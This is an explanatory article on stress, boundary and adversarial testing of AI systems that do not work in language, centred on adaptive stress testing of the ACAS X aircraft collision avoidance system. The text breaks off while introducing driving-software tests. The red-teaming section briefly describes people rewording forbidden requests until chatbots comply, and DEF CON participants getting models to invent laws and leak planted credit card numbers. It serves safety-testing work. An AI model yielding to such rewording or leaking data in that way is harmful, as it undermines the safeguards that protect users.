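# Stress testing and boundary testing of AI systems that do not work in language

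## What stress tests, boundary tests and adversarial tests are

Stress tests and boundary tests show how a system behaves at and beyond the limits of the conditions its makers designed it for. Both are much older than modern AI. Engineers run circuit boards hotter than their rated temperature, send servers more requests than they should ever receive, and type 31 February into booking forms. The same methods apply to AI systems, including the many that output something other than natural language, such as a steering command, a label for an X-ray, a map of tomorrow's air pressure, the structure of a protein or a move in a board game.

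In a closely related kind of test, the adversarial test, a person or an algorithm chooses inputs to make the system fail. Red-teaming, a term from military exercises and computer security, means testing by people or programs that play the attacker, though many people in AI now use it for any search for bad behaviour. That looser usage developed around chatbots, and it tends to draw attention away from engineering tests and from systems that are not chatbots.

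### Limits that someone wrote down

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Glossary of Computer System Software Development Terminology* (1995), a reference for the agency's inspectors, defines a stress test as one that runs a system "at or beyond the limits of its specified requirements". The wording comes from IEEE, the professional body of electrical and electronics engineers. IEEE's topic page *Stress Test* explains that engineers want to map the margin between normal operation and failure, not just confirm that a product works at its design point. They raise heat, voltage, vibration or humidity for hardware, and raise the workload for software until memory leaks and similar faults appear.

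The current international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering* (2022), defines stress testing more narrowly, as loading a system above its specified capacity or giving it less memory or other resources than the specified minimum. Tests between low and peak expected use count as load testing. The older, wider sense is more useful for AI systems, because they can fail when conditions are harder than their makers planned for. For example, a classifier may mislabel a street in fog even when it has enough memory and is not overloaded.

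To illustrate boundary testing, suppose a website must admit anyone aged 18 or over. This rule splits ages into two classes. The program should treat every age within a class alike, so a tester who tries 35, 47 and 62 learns very little. ISO/IEC/IEEE call each class an equivalence partition. Boundary-value analysis means testing where one partition meets the next, in this case with the ages 17, 18 and 19.

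Each of those values exposes a different mistake. If the programmer typed "greater than 18" instead of "at least 18", the program wrongly rejects 18-year-olds but handles every other age correctly, so only the test at 18 reveals the error. If the limit was mistyped as 17, the test at 17 fails. If the programmer wrote "equal to 18", the program passes at 17 and 18 but fails at 19. The FDA's glossary applies the same idea to outputs, so the tester also looks for inputs that produce results just below, at and just above a limit of the permitted range.

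The glossary lists stress testing and boundary-value testing as synonyms. That is excusable for simple programs, but the two differ in larger systems. A boundary test needs inputs on both sides of a limit, and these can be ordinary values, such as ages around 18. A stress test may start far beyond the limit and include no inputs within it.

These tests measure robustness, which the IEEE defines as the degree to which a system works correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. The word "degree" matters because every system fails somewhere, and a useful test shows where. The phrase "robustness testing" goes back to the Ballista project at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, whose researchers called standard operating system functions with awkward values and crashed some of the systems.

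### Limits that nobody wrote down

A learned classifier, a program whose rule comes from examples rather than from a programmer, could take a photograph of a face instead of a typed age and return "adult" or "minor". A boundary still separates the pictures that produce one answer from those that produce the other, but no line of code contains it. It is implicit in the numerical weights that training produced, and it runs through a very large space of possible pictures. A grey picture only 100 pixels wide and 100 high consists of 10,000 numbers. With 256 shades of grey per pixel, the number of possible pictures has more than 24,000 digits.

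So the tester has to find the boundary by experiment. One way is to take a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and darken it in steps, running the classifier after each one, until the label changes. This gives the limit for one photograph in one direction. The label for another face may change much sooner, and the label for the same face may hold under heavy darkening but change under a slight blur. Testers therefore usually use a set of pictures and record how performance falls as the change grows.

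Awadid and Robert's *On Assessing ML Model Robustness* sets out such a procedure for industry, as part of the French research programme Confiance.ai. Engineers first specify an intensity of disturbance and the largest deviation in the model's behaviour that they will tolerate at that intensity. They then apply the disturbance to the test data and compare the model's behaviour with its behaviour on the clean data. If the deviation is within tolerance, the model meets the requirement. If it is slightly too large, they lower the intensity until the model passes, and that intensity is the experimental limit. If it is far too large, they report the failure and stop. To get the whole curve of deviation against intensity, they can instead keep lowering the intensity until it is almost zero.

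An alternative is to prove mathematically that no disturbance within a given range changes the model's answer. Awadid and Robert note that this may be infeasible when a model is too complex or has no formal specification. They report trying the experimental procedure on weld inspection and demand forecasting, among other uses, but the results are confidential.

For a learned system, "beyond the limits" can mean outside either of two ranges. One is the operational design domain, which the system's makers may specify as the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds and so on) in which they intend it to work. The other is the range of data they trained it on, and an input unlike that data is called out-of-distribution. The two ranges need not match. A car company may declare that its software handles rain but have trained it on very little rain at night. A rainy night is then out-of-distribution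 even though the specification covers it, and a tester who consults only the specification will treat it as routine.

In 2022, an organiser from AI Village, the group that runs AI events at the yearly hacker conference DEF CON in Las Vegas, set up two image generators there and showed visitors how to break them. According to AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, one reliable way was to request a picture much larger than those in the training data. Each pixel the model produces depends on the text request and on a limited square of surrounding pixels, sized for training pictures. In a much larger picture, the squares for even fairly close pixels barely overlap, so too many patches produce their own fingers and the hand ends up with eight. This was close to a pure stress test, because visitors only had to increase one setting, without any trickery.

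### Who or what chooses the input

Stress tests and boundary tests differ from adversarial tests in how the tester picks inputs, and the same system can undergo all three. The example in the table is a camera system that detects pedestrians.

| The tester chooses | For example | A failure indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Typical inputs | Street scenes sampled from an ordinary week | Roughly how often the system errs in normal use |
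| Specified extremes | The heaviest rain and highest speed its makers allow | That the system does not cover its own specification |
| The likeliest failure | The most ordinary mix of dusk, speed and dark clothing that still produces a miss | How close to everyday use the trouble starts |
| The worst input an opponent can find | A shirt with a pattern designed to hide its wearer | How little an attacker needs to do, with no estimate of frequency |

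Searching for the most likely failure requires a model of how probable each situation is. Engineers have used this kind of search to test aircraft collision avoidance systems. An attacker, however, has no reason to care how probable a situation is. The best-known adversarial attacks change the label a classifier gives an image by altering the image too slightly for a person to notice.

Real attackers often use cruder methods. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft's red team, cites a study of 100 suspect web pages that had evaded a machine-learning detector of phishing pages, which are fake pages that steal passwords. The study found simple tricks such as cropped, masked and stretched logos. A stretched logo could also appear in a robustness test, but here it counts as adversarial because someone chose it to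 get past the detector.

Tests also differ in the access they need. A black-box test uses only the system's inputs and outputs, so outsiders can run it, and most of the stress tests described so far are black-box tests. The mathematically optimised attacks typically require full access to the model, and Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that most commercial systems do not provide this.

Stress, boundary and adversarial tests have long overlapped. The FDA's 1995 glossary defines "special case" testing, which uses inputs that seem likely to cause errors, such as zero or an empty string, and "worst case" testing, which combines upper and lower limits with the circumstances most likely to reveal errors. In both, the tester tries to make the program fail without playing the part of an attacker. The 2022 ISO/IEC/IEEE standard includes error guessing, in which testers draw on their knowledge of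 past failures, and fuzz testing, in which they feed in large volumes of random data. Security researchers use fuzz testing to look for vulnerabilities, although nobody designs the inputs to exploit a particular weakness.

In the toolset that Awadid and Robert describe, there is almost no distinction between stress tests and adversarial tests. One tool runs optimised adversarial attacks on neural networks. Another applies blur and noise to simulate camera vibration, shifting focus and dead sensor lines, and the paper calls these "attacks" too, although no adversary is involved. There is little risk of confusion within an engineering team that knows where its inputs came from, but a reader who sees only "the model survived seven attacks" cannot tell whether anybody tried to defeat it.

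### The quarrel over "red-teaming"

Military planners in the Cold War marked the enemy side red and their own side blue. Security professionals borrowed the colours for exercises in which a red team tries to break into a building or network and a blue team defends it, and AI developers took the term "red teaming" from them. The term reached a wide audience in August 2023 through a DEF CON event that the White House had helped to arrange, where about 2,200 people spent a weekend trying to make chatbots from leading AI companies misbehave. They got the models to make arithmetic errors, invent laws and disclose planted credit card numbers.

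Soon afterwards, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published an analysis asking what "red-teaming" now meant. It cited "some experts" who consider prompting a chatbot into misbehaviour closer to boundary or stress testing of software than to red-teaming in the security sense. It added that the narrow usage implicitly excludes AI systems other than language models, although those systems also need to work under stressful or unusual conditions.

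CSET does not name the experts in the text of its analysis. The closest named match is Sven Cattell, founder of the AI Village and an organiser of the exercise. In the abstract of a 2024 talk, included in tl;dr sec's *Every AI Talk from BSidesLV and BlackHat USA 2024*, Cattell called the event "misnamed" and counted himself among the people abusing the term. He complained that much of the new work has no adversary. Some of it protects a company's brand by making a model less likely to produce bad output, and some of it is safety assessment, such as tests for bias. He did not call this work boundary testing, so that half of the claim still depends on the unnamed experts.

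By these definitions, the claim is half right. Someone who rewords a forbidden request until the chatbot complies is finding a boundary by experiment, from outside the system, much as a tester does by darkening a photograph. But participants earned points for making the models fail, so they were also choosing inputs adversarially. The exercise mostly lacked other common kinds of attack, such as stealing the model, corrupting its training data or breaking into the software around it.

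CSET's point about omitted systems has held up better. When its staff returned to the conference a year later, they found that "AI red-teaming" had widely become shorthand for adversarial testing by prompt, which they judged useful only for certain types of model (CSET, 2024). According to the AI Village's recap, the organisers of the original event, the best-known red-teaming exercise in AI, first planned it for image generators alone. They dropped images because a disturbing picture affects people more than a disturbing paragraph, and then ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and drew attention to text.

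Practitioners reply that red-teaming now covers more than simulated hacking, and that it should. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that in its early years the team concentrated on conventional security flaws and on attacks that let inputs evade older machine-learning models. Its present framework does not assume hostile intent, so the team plays both attackers and ordinary users who run into failures by accident. At DEF CON, for example, a visitor who typed "good nurses" into one of the image generators, with no bad purpose, got indecent pictures.

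Microsoft is surely right that someone should test for harm to ordinary users, but that doesn't mean those tests should share a name with simulated attacks. When "red-teaming" covers both, a buyer who learns that a product "passed red-teaming" can't tell whether the testers imitated attackers or ordinary users. Microsoft's usage also widens the range of people who might trigger a failure much more than the range of systems under test, since its lessons concern more than 100 generative AI products.

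ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the overview part of a new series on testing AI, requires testers of AI systems to follow the established international process for software testing and lists boundary-value analysis among the techniques for designing tests. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 7, a planned document registered as a project in April 2025, is about red-teaming and covers "all types of AI systems". A separate part covers prompt-based text systems. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Part 3, still a draft, covers verification and validation through formal methods, simulation and evaluation. In these published and planned standards, red-teaming is one method among several and can be used on any kind of AI. Legislators use their own wording, which does not always match the engineers'.

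### Outputs that nobody can judge by reading

Every test needs a test oracle, the rule or procedure for deciding whether an output passes or fails. For the age check, the oracle is the written rule. In the ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary, a test case must include an expected result, which comes from the specification "or another source". With learned systems, nearly all the difficulty is in getting expected results from another source. Engineers use a photo classifier, for example, because they cannot write down the correct label for every possible photograph.

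It can be hard to decide what counts as a failure in a chatbot too. At the 2023 exercise, one participant got a model to state that doctors have more value than people in other professions, and CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes how the expert judges disagreed about whether that was a failure. The organisers of the 2024 event tried to set the rule in advance by defining a flaw as a significant departure from the model card, the document in which developers describe how a model should behave. They also asked participants to show that a bad output was statistically likely. Human judges still worked through the whole weekend, but they could at least read the answers and argue about them.

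Nobody can tell whether a list of motor commands or the coordinates of several thousand atoms are correct just by looking at them, and a false weather map can look as plausible as a true one. The tester therefore has to define what counts as a pass before the test begins. There are a few standard ways to do this, all imperfect.

- The tester can compare outputs with labelled examples. This works as far as the labels go, and ISO/IEC caution that "ground truth", the usual term for such labels, need not match the real-world value. Labels also tend to be scarcest for rare and extreme conditions, which is where a stress test happens.

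- In metamorphic testing the tester states how a change in the input should affect the output. If a photograph shows an adult, its mirror image should also produce "adult". Nobody needs to know the person's real age. The weakness is that a model can be consistently wrong and pass.

- Back-to-back testing runs a second system on the same inputs and takes its outputs as the expected results. This depends on the second system being right, and two models with similar training data may well share their mistakes.

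- The tester can set a maximum deviation from the system's own behaviour on clean inputs, as in the Confiance.ai procedure. A classifier that answers "adult" to every photograph never deviates from itself and passes at any intensity, so this rule is only worth something alongside a check of ordinary accuracy.

A pass rule can produce two kinds of error. A false rejection occurs when a system fails a test that no system could pass, such as finding a face in a photograph that has been blurred to an even grey. A false acceptance occurs when a system passes a test that is too easy to show anything, such as classifying an image after a change in brightness too small to affect any classifier. Making tests harder lowers the risk of false acceptance but raises the risk of false rejection. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the failed tests could have been passed.

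Most inputs to non-language systems are continuous signals such as brightness, distance or wind speed. A tester can increase fog by a measured amount, whereas there is no agreed scale for how far one wording of a question is from another. But unlike whole-number ages, which have nothing between 17 and 18, continuous signals always have values between the ones tested. A tester who tries visibility at 50 metres and at 100 metres does not know for certain what happens at 75. Conditions also combine, so a car that copes with fog and with low sun separately may fail when it meets both.

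Finally, the output may take effect before anyone can check it. Someone usually reads a chatbot's wrong answer before it does damage, although this is less true of chatbots that act as agents. A braking system's mistake affects the car's movement immediately, so engineers cannot look for the system's limits by trial and error in traffic. Instead, they use simulators, closed tracks and recorded data, and then have to establish whether a failure belongs to the system or to the simulator. A person usually does see forecasts and scan labels before they take effect, but often cannot spot an error, because they used the machine for an answer that was hard to see.

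## Aircraft collision avoidance: searching for the likeliest near miss

Large airliners carry a computer that tracks other aircraft and, when one is about to come too close, instructs the pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. The current system is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Its intended replacement is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), a family of systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed with MIT Lincoln Laboratory and others. The family includes ACAS Xa for airliners, ACAS Xu for large uncrewed aircraft, and variants for helicopters and small drones. Engineers stress-tested a prototype of ACAS Xa by training a program to fly simulated aircraft into each other.

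Collision avoidance has an unusually simple test oracle. Two aircraft have a near mid-air collision when they are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. A simulator can check this unambiguously at every step. The hard part is finding failures, because a mature system produces very few.

### Advice from a table

People wrote the rules that TCAS follows. According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines to estimate when the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will then be. If both numbers are small, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds, and picks the direction that leaves more room. It then picks the gentlest rate that gives enough separation. Over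 many years, engineers added and tuned many special rules to allow for sensor errors and differences between pilots. The justification for some of these rules has been lost, according to *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, 2010).

The rules also failed when a pilot did something they did not allow for. In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. One pilot followed an air traffic controller's instructions to descend, although TCAS had advised a climb. The other descended as TCAS had advised, and TCAS did not reverse that advice in time.

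For ACAS X, the engineers supplied a model of how aircraft are likely to move and a list of penalties. The penalty is large for a near mid-air collision and small for an alert, with extra penalties for reversing an instruction or demanding a steeper climb. A computer then derives the advice by dynamic programming, which works backwards in time from the moment of a possible collision, when the penalty for each relative position is obvious. For the time step before, it averages the penalties of the positions that might follow each possible instruction, weighted by their probabilities, and adds the penalty for the instruction itself. It stores the instruction with the lowest total and moves back another step.

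In 2012 this took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates the positions and speeds of the aircraft once a second and looks up what to do.

The table is optimal only for the model and penalties used to compute it, and it contains advice that nobody wrote. In a simplified version, the best action with fewer than five seconds left is to give no alert, presumably because the pilot could not react in time. Testers cannot check such a table line by line against its designers' intentions, so they have to test it in encounters between aircraft.

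### Why random simulation runs out

The obvious way to estimate the failure rate is to draw encounters at random from a statistical model of air traffic, simulate each one and count the near collisions. The estimate is sound to the extent that the traffic model is accurate, but it is much less informative when the count is zero.

Suppose n independent runs produce no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, that chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So a thousand runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million runs without a failure.

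Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, had this problem when they tested the driving software of a commercial truck. Their 2,000 random simulations took 26 hours and produced no collisions. By the same formula, that result is compatible with a collision rate of one in 670 runs.

Random simulation worked for ACAS X, given enough computing. MIT Lincoln Laboratory compared it with TCAS on more than 75 million simulated encounters. The near-collision rate was 3.6 per 10,000 encounters with ACAS Xa and 4.4 per 10,000 with TCAS, a reduction of 17%. Two other sets of encounters gave reductions of 20% and 54%. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a research computing centre in Massachusetts, reports a total of billions of virtual flight hours. But repeating such a campaign for every prototype takes a lot of computing,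 and engineers trying to repair a system need examples of failure more than they need a failure rate.

### How adaptive stress testing works

Adaptive stress testing replaces blind sampling with a search. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used a reinforcement-learning agent to disturb the simulated flight. The agent is a program that learns by trial and error to maximize its reward.

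1. The simulator draws a starting position from a statistical model of US radar data, favouring positions likely to lead to a near collision. It keeps this position for the whole search.
2. At each simulated second, the agent chooses a disturbance. Here that means what the pilots do of their own accord: speed up, turn, climb or descend.
3. The simulator moves the aircraft and passes sensor readings to ACAS X. If ACAS X issues an instruction, the simulated pilot obeys it exactly after five seconds, or after three if it changes an earlier instruction. Turns and changes of speed remain under the agent's control.
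4. The simulator returns how probable the disturbance was, whether a near collision has occurred and how close the aircraft have come.
5. The run ends at a near collision or after 50 steps. The agent adds up its reward and tries again from the same start.

If a run ends in a near collision, the agent receives a fixed bonus. Otherwise, it receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, which is the gap between the aircraft at their closest. At every step before the end, its reward is the natural logarithm of the disturbance's probability, which is close to zero for an ordinary manoeuvre and strongly negative for a very unusual one.

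Here are two invented paths of three disturbances each, with a bonus of 1,000 and the miss distance in feet.

| | Ordinary flying | Odd flying |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the disturbances | 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.02, 0.05 |
| Sum of their logarithms | −2.3 | −9.2 |
| Outcome | Miss by 900 feet: −900 | Near collision: +1,000 |
| Total reward | −902.3 | +990.8 |

The odd path scores far higher, so the agent first learns to cause failures. If it then finds a variant of that path whose middle disturbance has a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.02, the logarithms add up to −6.9 and the total rises to 993.1. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely path to a near collision has the highest total. The agent gets no extra reward for a more violent failure. Until it finds a failure, the miss distance guides it, since a miss by 600 feet scores better than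 one by 900.

The bonus has to be large enough that the near collision scores higher than the ordinary path. With no bonus and the miss distance in nautical miles, the ordinary path would score −2.5 and the near collision −9.2, so the agent would learn to leave the aircraft on the ordinary path.

The results are useful because the search favours likely disturbances. If a pilot dives at a neighbouring aircraft at the last moment, the two will collide whatever the computer advises, and engineers can do little with such a case. The agent is penalised for every implausible move, unlike an opponent trained only to beat a Go program.

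The FAA supplied ACAS X as compiled software, so the testers could not read its internal state or set it to the middle of an encounter. They worked around this by having the agent choose seeds, the starting values from which a computer generates random numbers. The simulator uses each seed to draw a disturbance from the statistical model. Because the same seed always gives the same numbers, the agent can return to an earlier situation by restarting the encounter and replaying its list of seeds.

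This makes the method a black-box test of ACAS X, but it still needs a simulator whose seeds the tester can set and that can calculate the probability of each disturbance. Someone with only the finished product could not run the test.

Seeds have no meaningful order. Seed 41 may produce a gentle left turn and seed 42 a steep climb, so the agent cannot improve a path by nudging its seeds up or down. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method also common in Go programs. The starting position is the root of a tree, each seed is a branch, and each node stands for the list of seeds that leads to it. For every branch, the program keeps the average reward that earlier runs collected from there onwards. On a new run it moves down the tree, and at each node it takes the seed with the highest value of

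Q + c √(ln N / m)

where Q is that average, N is the number of visits to the node, m is the number of times the program has tried this seed there, and c is a constant, set at 100 in these tests. The square root is large for a seed with few trials, so the program returns now and then to branches that did badly at first.

The program can't try every seed, so it adds a new branch to a node only when the node has fewer than 0.5 × N^0.85 branches, where N is the number of visits to that node. After 100 visits, this allows about 25 branches. The program uses the remaining visits to evaluate existing branches. When it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds a node for that position and finishes the run with random seeds. It makes 2,000 runs for each two-aircraft encounter and returns the best run.

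### What the search found

Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. In a separate test on a laptop, they compared tree search with random sampling, giving each the same computing time. Tree search found more near collisions the longer it ran, while random sampling found none.

The starting positions were dangerous by design, and the agent had 2,000 attempts at each, so the 18% is not a failure rate. The other 82 encounters can't be counted as safe either, because the search may have missed a failure.

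Timing explains many of the near collisions. In one example, ACAS X issues an instruction to the pilot of the higher aircraft to climb, which is sensible at the time. During the five seconds before the pilot responds, the two aircraft cross in altitude, so the pilot, now below the other aircraft, climbs towards it. ACAS X reverses the instruction, but the pilot again needs time to respond, and the near collision occurs 36 seconds into the encounter. The aircraft are also turning towards each other, which leaves less time. Lee and colleagues found that most failures had several such causes.

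Other failures required stranger behaviour from pilots, such as manoeuvring hard against the instruction before obeying it, or flying level and then accelerating vertically towards an aircraft they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues think the sudden manoeuvres are even rarer than their model implies, because real pilots first receive a warning of nearby traffic that the simulator left out. ACAS X could guard against such manoeuvres by intervening earlier, but it would then interrupt many more harmless flights.

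With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. The starting positions were artificial, with the aircraft evenly spaced on a circle and all heading for the centre. The most important discovery was a fault in how the aircraft coordinate.

In ACAS X, each pair of aircraft exchanges messages to settle which one climbs and which one descends. Suppose aircraft A is to pass above B and C, and B is to pass above C. Then A climbs, C descends, and B, which receives one message to descend and one to climb, stays level. But if A is to pass above B, B above C, and C above A, all three receive contradictory messages. In the simulation, all three were given the same vertical rate, so they kept closing horizontally without separating vertically, and a near collision occurred after 38 seconds.

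The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem when Lee and colleagues reported it, and both they and the TCAS developers were working on it. Still, the search found a real fault without any hint of where to look. Another three-aircraft failure is harder to interpret, because one aircraft was caught between a neighbour below and another descending from above, and Lee and colleagues could not tell whether any system could have got it out.

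### ACAS X against TCAS

A replacement may also fail where the old system would have handled the situation. To look for such cases, Lee and colleagues used differential adaptive stress testing, running two simulators side by side with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS. The agent received the bonus if ACAS X had a near collision and lost the same amount if TCAS had one. It was also rewarded for bringing the ACAS X aircraft closer together and keeping the TCAS aircraft apart, and it was still penalized for unlikely disturbances in both simulators.

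They searched from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best paths from each, for a total of 27,000. In 28 of these paths, ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. They then reversed the roles of the two systems, and in 39 of the 27,000 paths from that search, TCAS failed and ACAS X did not.

The difference between 28 and 39 is weak evidence that ACAS X is safer, though Lee and colleagues call the result reassuring. If both systems were equally prone to fail alone, 67 independent failures would split at least that unevenly about one time in five, and these failures are not independent, since several may be variants from the same starting position. Counting starting positions is better. The ACAS X failures came from 10 of them and the TCAS failures from 22, a split that chance would produce about one time in twenty. The millions of random encounters provide stronger evidence that ACAS X is safer.

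The differential search was more useful for showing where ACAS X does worse than TCAS. ACAS X alerts later, which is one reason it halved the number of alerts in simulation. In one failure, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS warned both pilots early enough, but ACAS X did not. The TCAS failures often involved reversed instructions. In one, two aircraft approached each other almost head-on at the same height, and delays in responding to instructions made them cross in altitude three times before the near collision.

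This design also deals with much of the problem of false rejection. If TCAS gets through an encounter, the encounter was probably survivable, so a failure by ACAS X is more likely to be the system's fault. This inference can fail, because once the systems give different advice, the same seed can produce different disturbances in the two simulators.

### What a list of near collisions leaves open

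Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, argue that the most likely failure gives a bound, since no other failure is more likely. This bound applies to single paths and is little guide to the total risk, because many paths, each slightly less likely than the most likely one, can add up to a considerable risk. The bound also holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and Koren and colleagues warn that the search can settle on a path that is merely better than its neighbours.

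The likelihoods are hard to use for other reasons. Lee and colleagues give one near collision a value of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. This is a probability density, which can be used to rank paths but can't be converted into accidents per flight hour. It also leaves out the probability of the starting position. One of the cases in which only ACAS X failed began with the aircraft in positions they might never reach in practice.

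Most importantly, the search can find only failures that the simulator permits. The sensors in these tests had no noise, and every pilot eventually obeyed every instruction. The search therefore could not have found the accident at Überlingen, where one pilot followed the controller and ignored TCAS. A tester can add disobedient pilots to the model, but must then choose how often they disobey, and the ranking of failures will depend on that rate.

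### Estimating rates and proving safety

Other methods address some of these gaps. Importance sampling estimates a failure rate by drawing dangerous conditions more often than they really occur and then correcting for it. If the sampler draws a certain sharp turn 100 times as often as it really occurs, each failure with that turn counts as one hundredth of a failure.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes subset simulation, which splits a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. Suppose one encounter in ten brings two aircraft within a mile, one in ten of those brings them within half a mile, and so on through six stages. The probability of reaching the last stage is then one in a million, but the tester never has to measure anything rarer than one in ten, because each stage starts from the runs that met the previous stage's threshold. *From Research to Practice* (2026),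 a review of methods for testing automated cars, reports that practitioners already use such techniques but have trouble with them when a scenario has many variables. The resulting rate also can't be more accurate than the simulator.

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) defines testing as checking a selection of a system's possible behaviours and verification as proving that all of them satisfy a requirement. Researchers have applied two formal verification methods, exhaustive checking and theorem proving, to ACAS X. The proofs cover every case in the mathematical model, but researchers usually have to simplify the model or treat only part of the system to make the proofs feasible.

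The best-known proofs concern ACAS Xu. Researchers compressed its large table into 45 small neural networks, each with 300 neurons between its inputs and outputs. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the intruding aircraft, and scores five options: no alert, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about such networks.

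Each of these neurons outputs either zero or its input unchanged, so once Reluplex fixes which neurons output zero, the network reduces to linear equations. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one, so Reluplex divides the problem into cases only where it must. It proved, for example, that within a stated range of distances and speeds, the networks never output "no alert" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. For another requirement, it found an input on which the requirement failed.

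These results are stronger than any test because they cover every point between the ones a tester might try. But they concern only the advice at a single moment, not whether two aircraft will miss each other after a minute of advice, delayed reactions and turns, which Lee and colleagues simulated. The networks are also tiny by modern standards. For a large system, developers often have to choose in practice between a proof about a simplified model and a search through a detailed one, and a careful developer would want both.

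### Varied failures and real machines

Warner and colleagues compared adaptive stress testing with a newer method on their truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the agent adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. After training, 94.6% of the agent's runs ended in a collision, but the collisions followed much the same pattern because the agent kept repeating an approach that worked.

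The newer method, diffusion-based failure sampling, trains a generative model to produce whole sequences of errors. The testers keep the 30% of sequences that bring the vehicles closest together, retrain the model on those and repeat. Only nine of its 300 final runs ended in a collision, and each collision took over 20 times as much computation as with the adaptive stress testing agent. But its failures were more varied and much more likely, with an average log-probability of about −1,490, compared with −2,870 for the agent. Adaptive stress testing is meant to find the most likely failure, but it fell short here partly because the agent kept adding errors that did nothing to cause the crash.

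Warner and colleagues also checked whether the truck could have avoided the nine collisions. To avoid four of them, it would have had to brake harder than it physically can, so only five count against the software. They did not test whether any of the failures would occur on a real truck.

Failures in a simulator often do not happen on the real system, and real failures may not show up in the simulator. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for handling this mismatch. The method runs many simulations and a few tests on the target system, which take more resources, and learns how the two differ. It then uses the simulator's predictions, corrected for that difference, to choose the next target test. With the same number of target tests, it found up to twice as many failures as random choice and other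 adaptive methods. In two of the four tasks, the target was itself a simulation. The other two used a walking robot and recorded images from real roads.

Sitorus and colleagues apply adaptive stress testing to ships, using an agent that steers several other vessels into the path of the one under test. The agent was still effective when they replaced the ship's collision-avoidance software with a different version. That could save developers from training a new agent for every update.

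### Approved, but not yet flying

RTCA, the US body that writes standards for avionics, accepted ACAS X in September 2018, and the stress tests were part of the case for it. Lee and colleagues expected airlines to adopt it widely soon. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) allows large turbine aeroplanes to carry ACAS Xa instead of the current version of TCAS, and EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) covers both systems.

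Although ACAS Xa is permitted, no ACAS Xa system was in operation in Europe as of June 2026, according to AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026). Cam Morast, a product manager at the avionics maker ACSS, told the magazine that the FAA requires ACAS Xa only on entirely new aircraft types, so the industry would not see it until 2035 to 2040. The International Federation of Airworthiness, however, states that ACAS Xa is already replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft. Morast is the more reliable source because ACSS appears to be the only major avionics company making this kind of equipment.

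Pressure to move faster has grown since January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. They were below the altitude at which TCAS, by design, stops giving instructions, so better advice above that altitude would have made no difference. The US accident investigators recommended, for the first time according to The Air Current, that the FAA make ACAS X mandatory, and asked it to study whether the limit could safely be lower. In November, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported a deal in Congress that centres on a different technology, a receiver that shows pilots the positions other aircraft broadcast but does not tell them how to avoid a collision. Until airlines fly ACAS Xa, nobody can compare the near collisions that the search found with those that happen in service.

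## Driving software in simulation: does passing a hard test imply passing an easier one?

Driving software that passes a hard test may still fail an easier one. Stress testing is efficient when one hard test can replace many easier ones, as it can for a bridge. Engineers who have loaded a bridge to 40 tonnes can skip lighter loads because these strain the same parts in the same way, only less. Driving software, however, has to choose between actions, such as waiting at a junction or pulling out, and making the situation easier may also change its choice.

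*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Changwen Li, Joseph Sifakis, Rongjie Yan and Jian Zhang, tests whether eight open autopilots are "rational", meaning that passing a harder test implies passing every easier test of the same kind. Four of the autopilots (Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL) are modular, with separate programs for tasks such as recognising objects and planning a path. The other four (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive) are end-to-end AI systems, in which a neural network learns to turn sensor data into driving decisions more or less directly.

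### The hardest test a car can pass

Li and colleagues tested the car in four situations where it has to give way to another vehicle: merging at a yield sign, changing lanes, crossing an intersection with yield signs, and crossing one with traffic lights. A third vehicle is stopped on the road some way beyond the point where the two paths meet. Because the other vehicle has priority, it can follow a fixed script without reacting to the car under test, which keeps the situation simple enough to analyse on paper.

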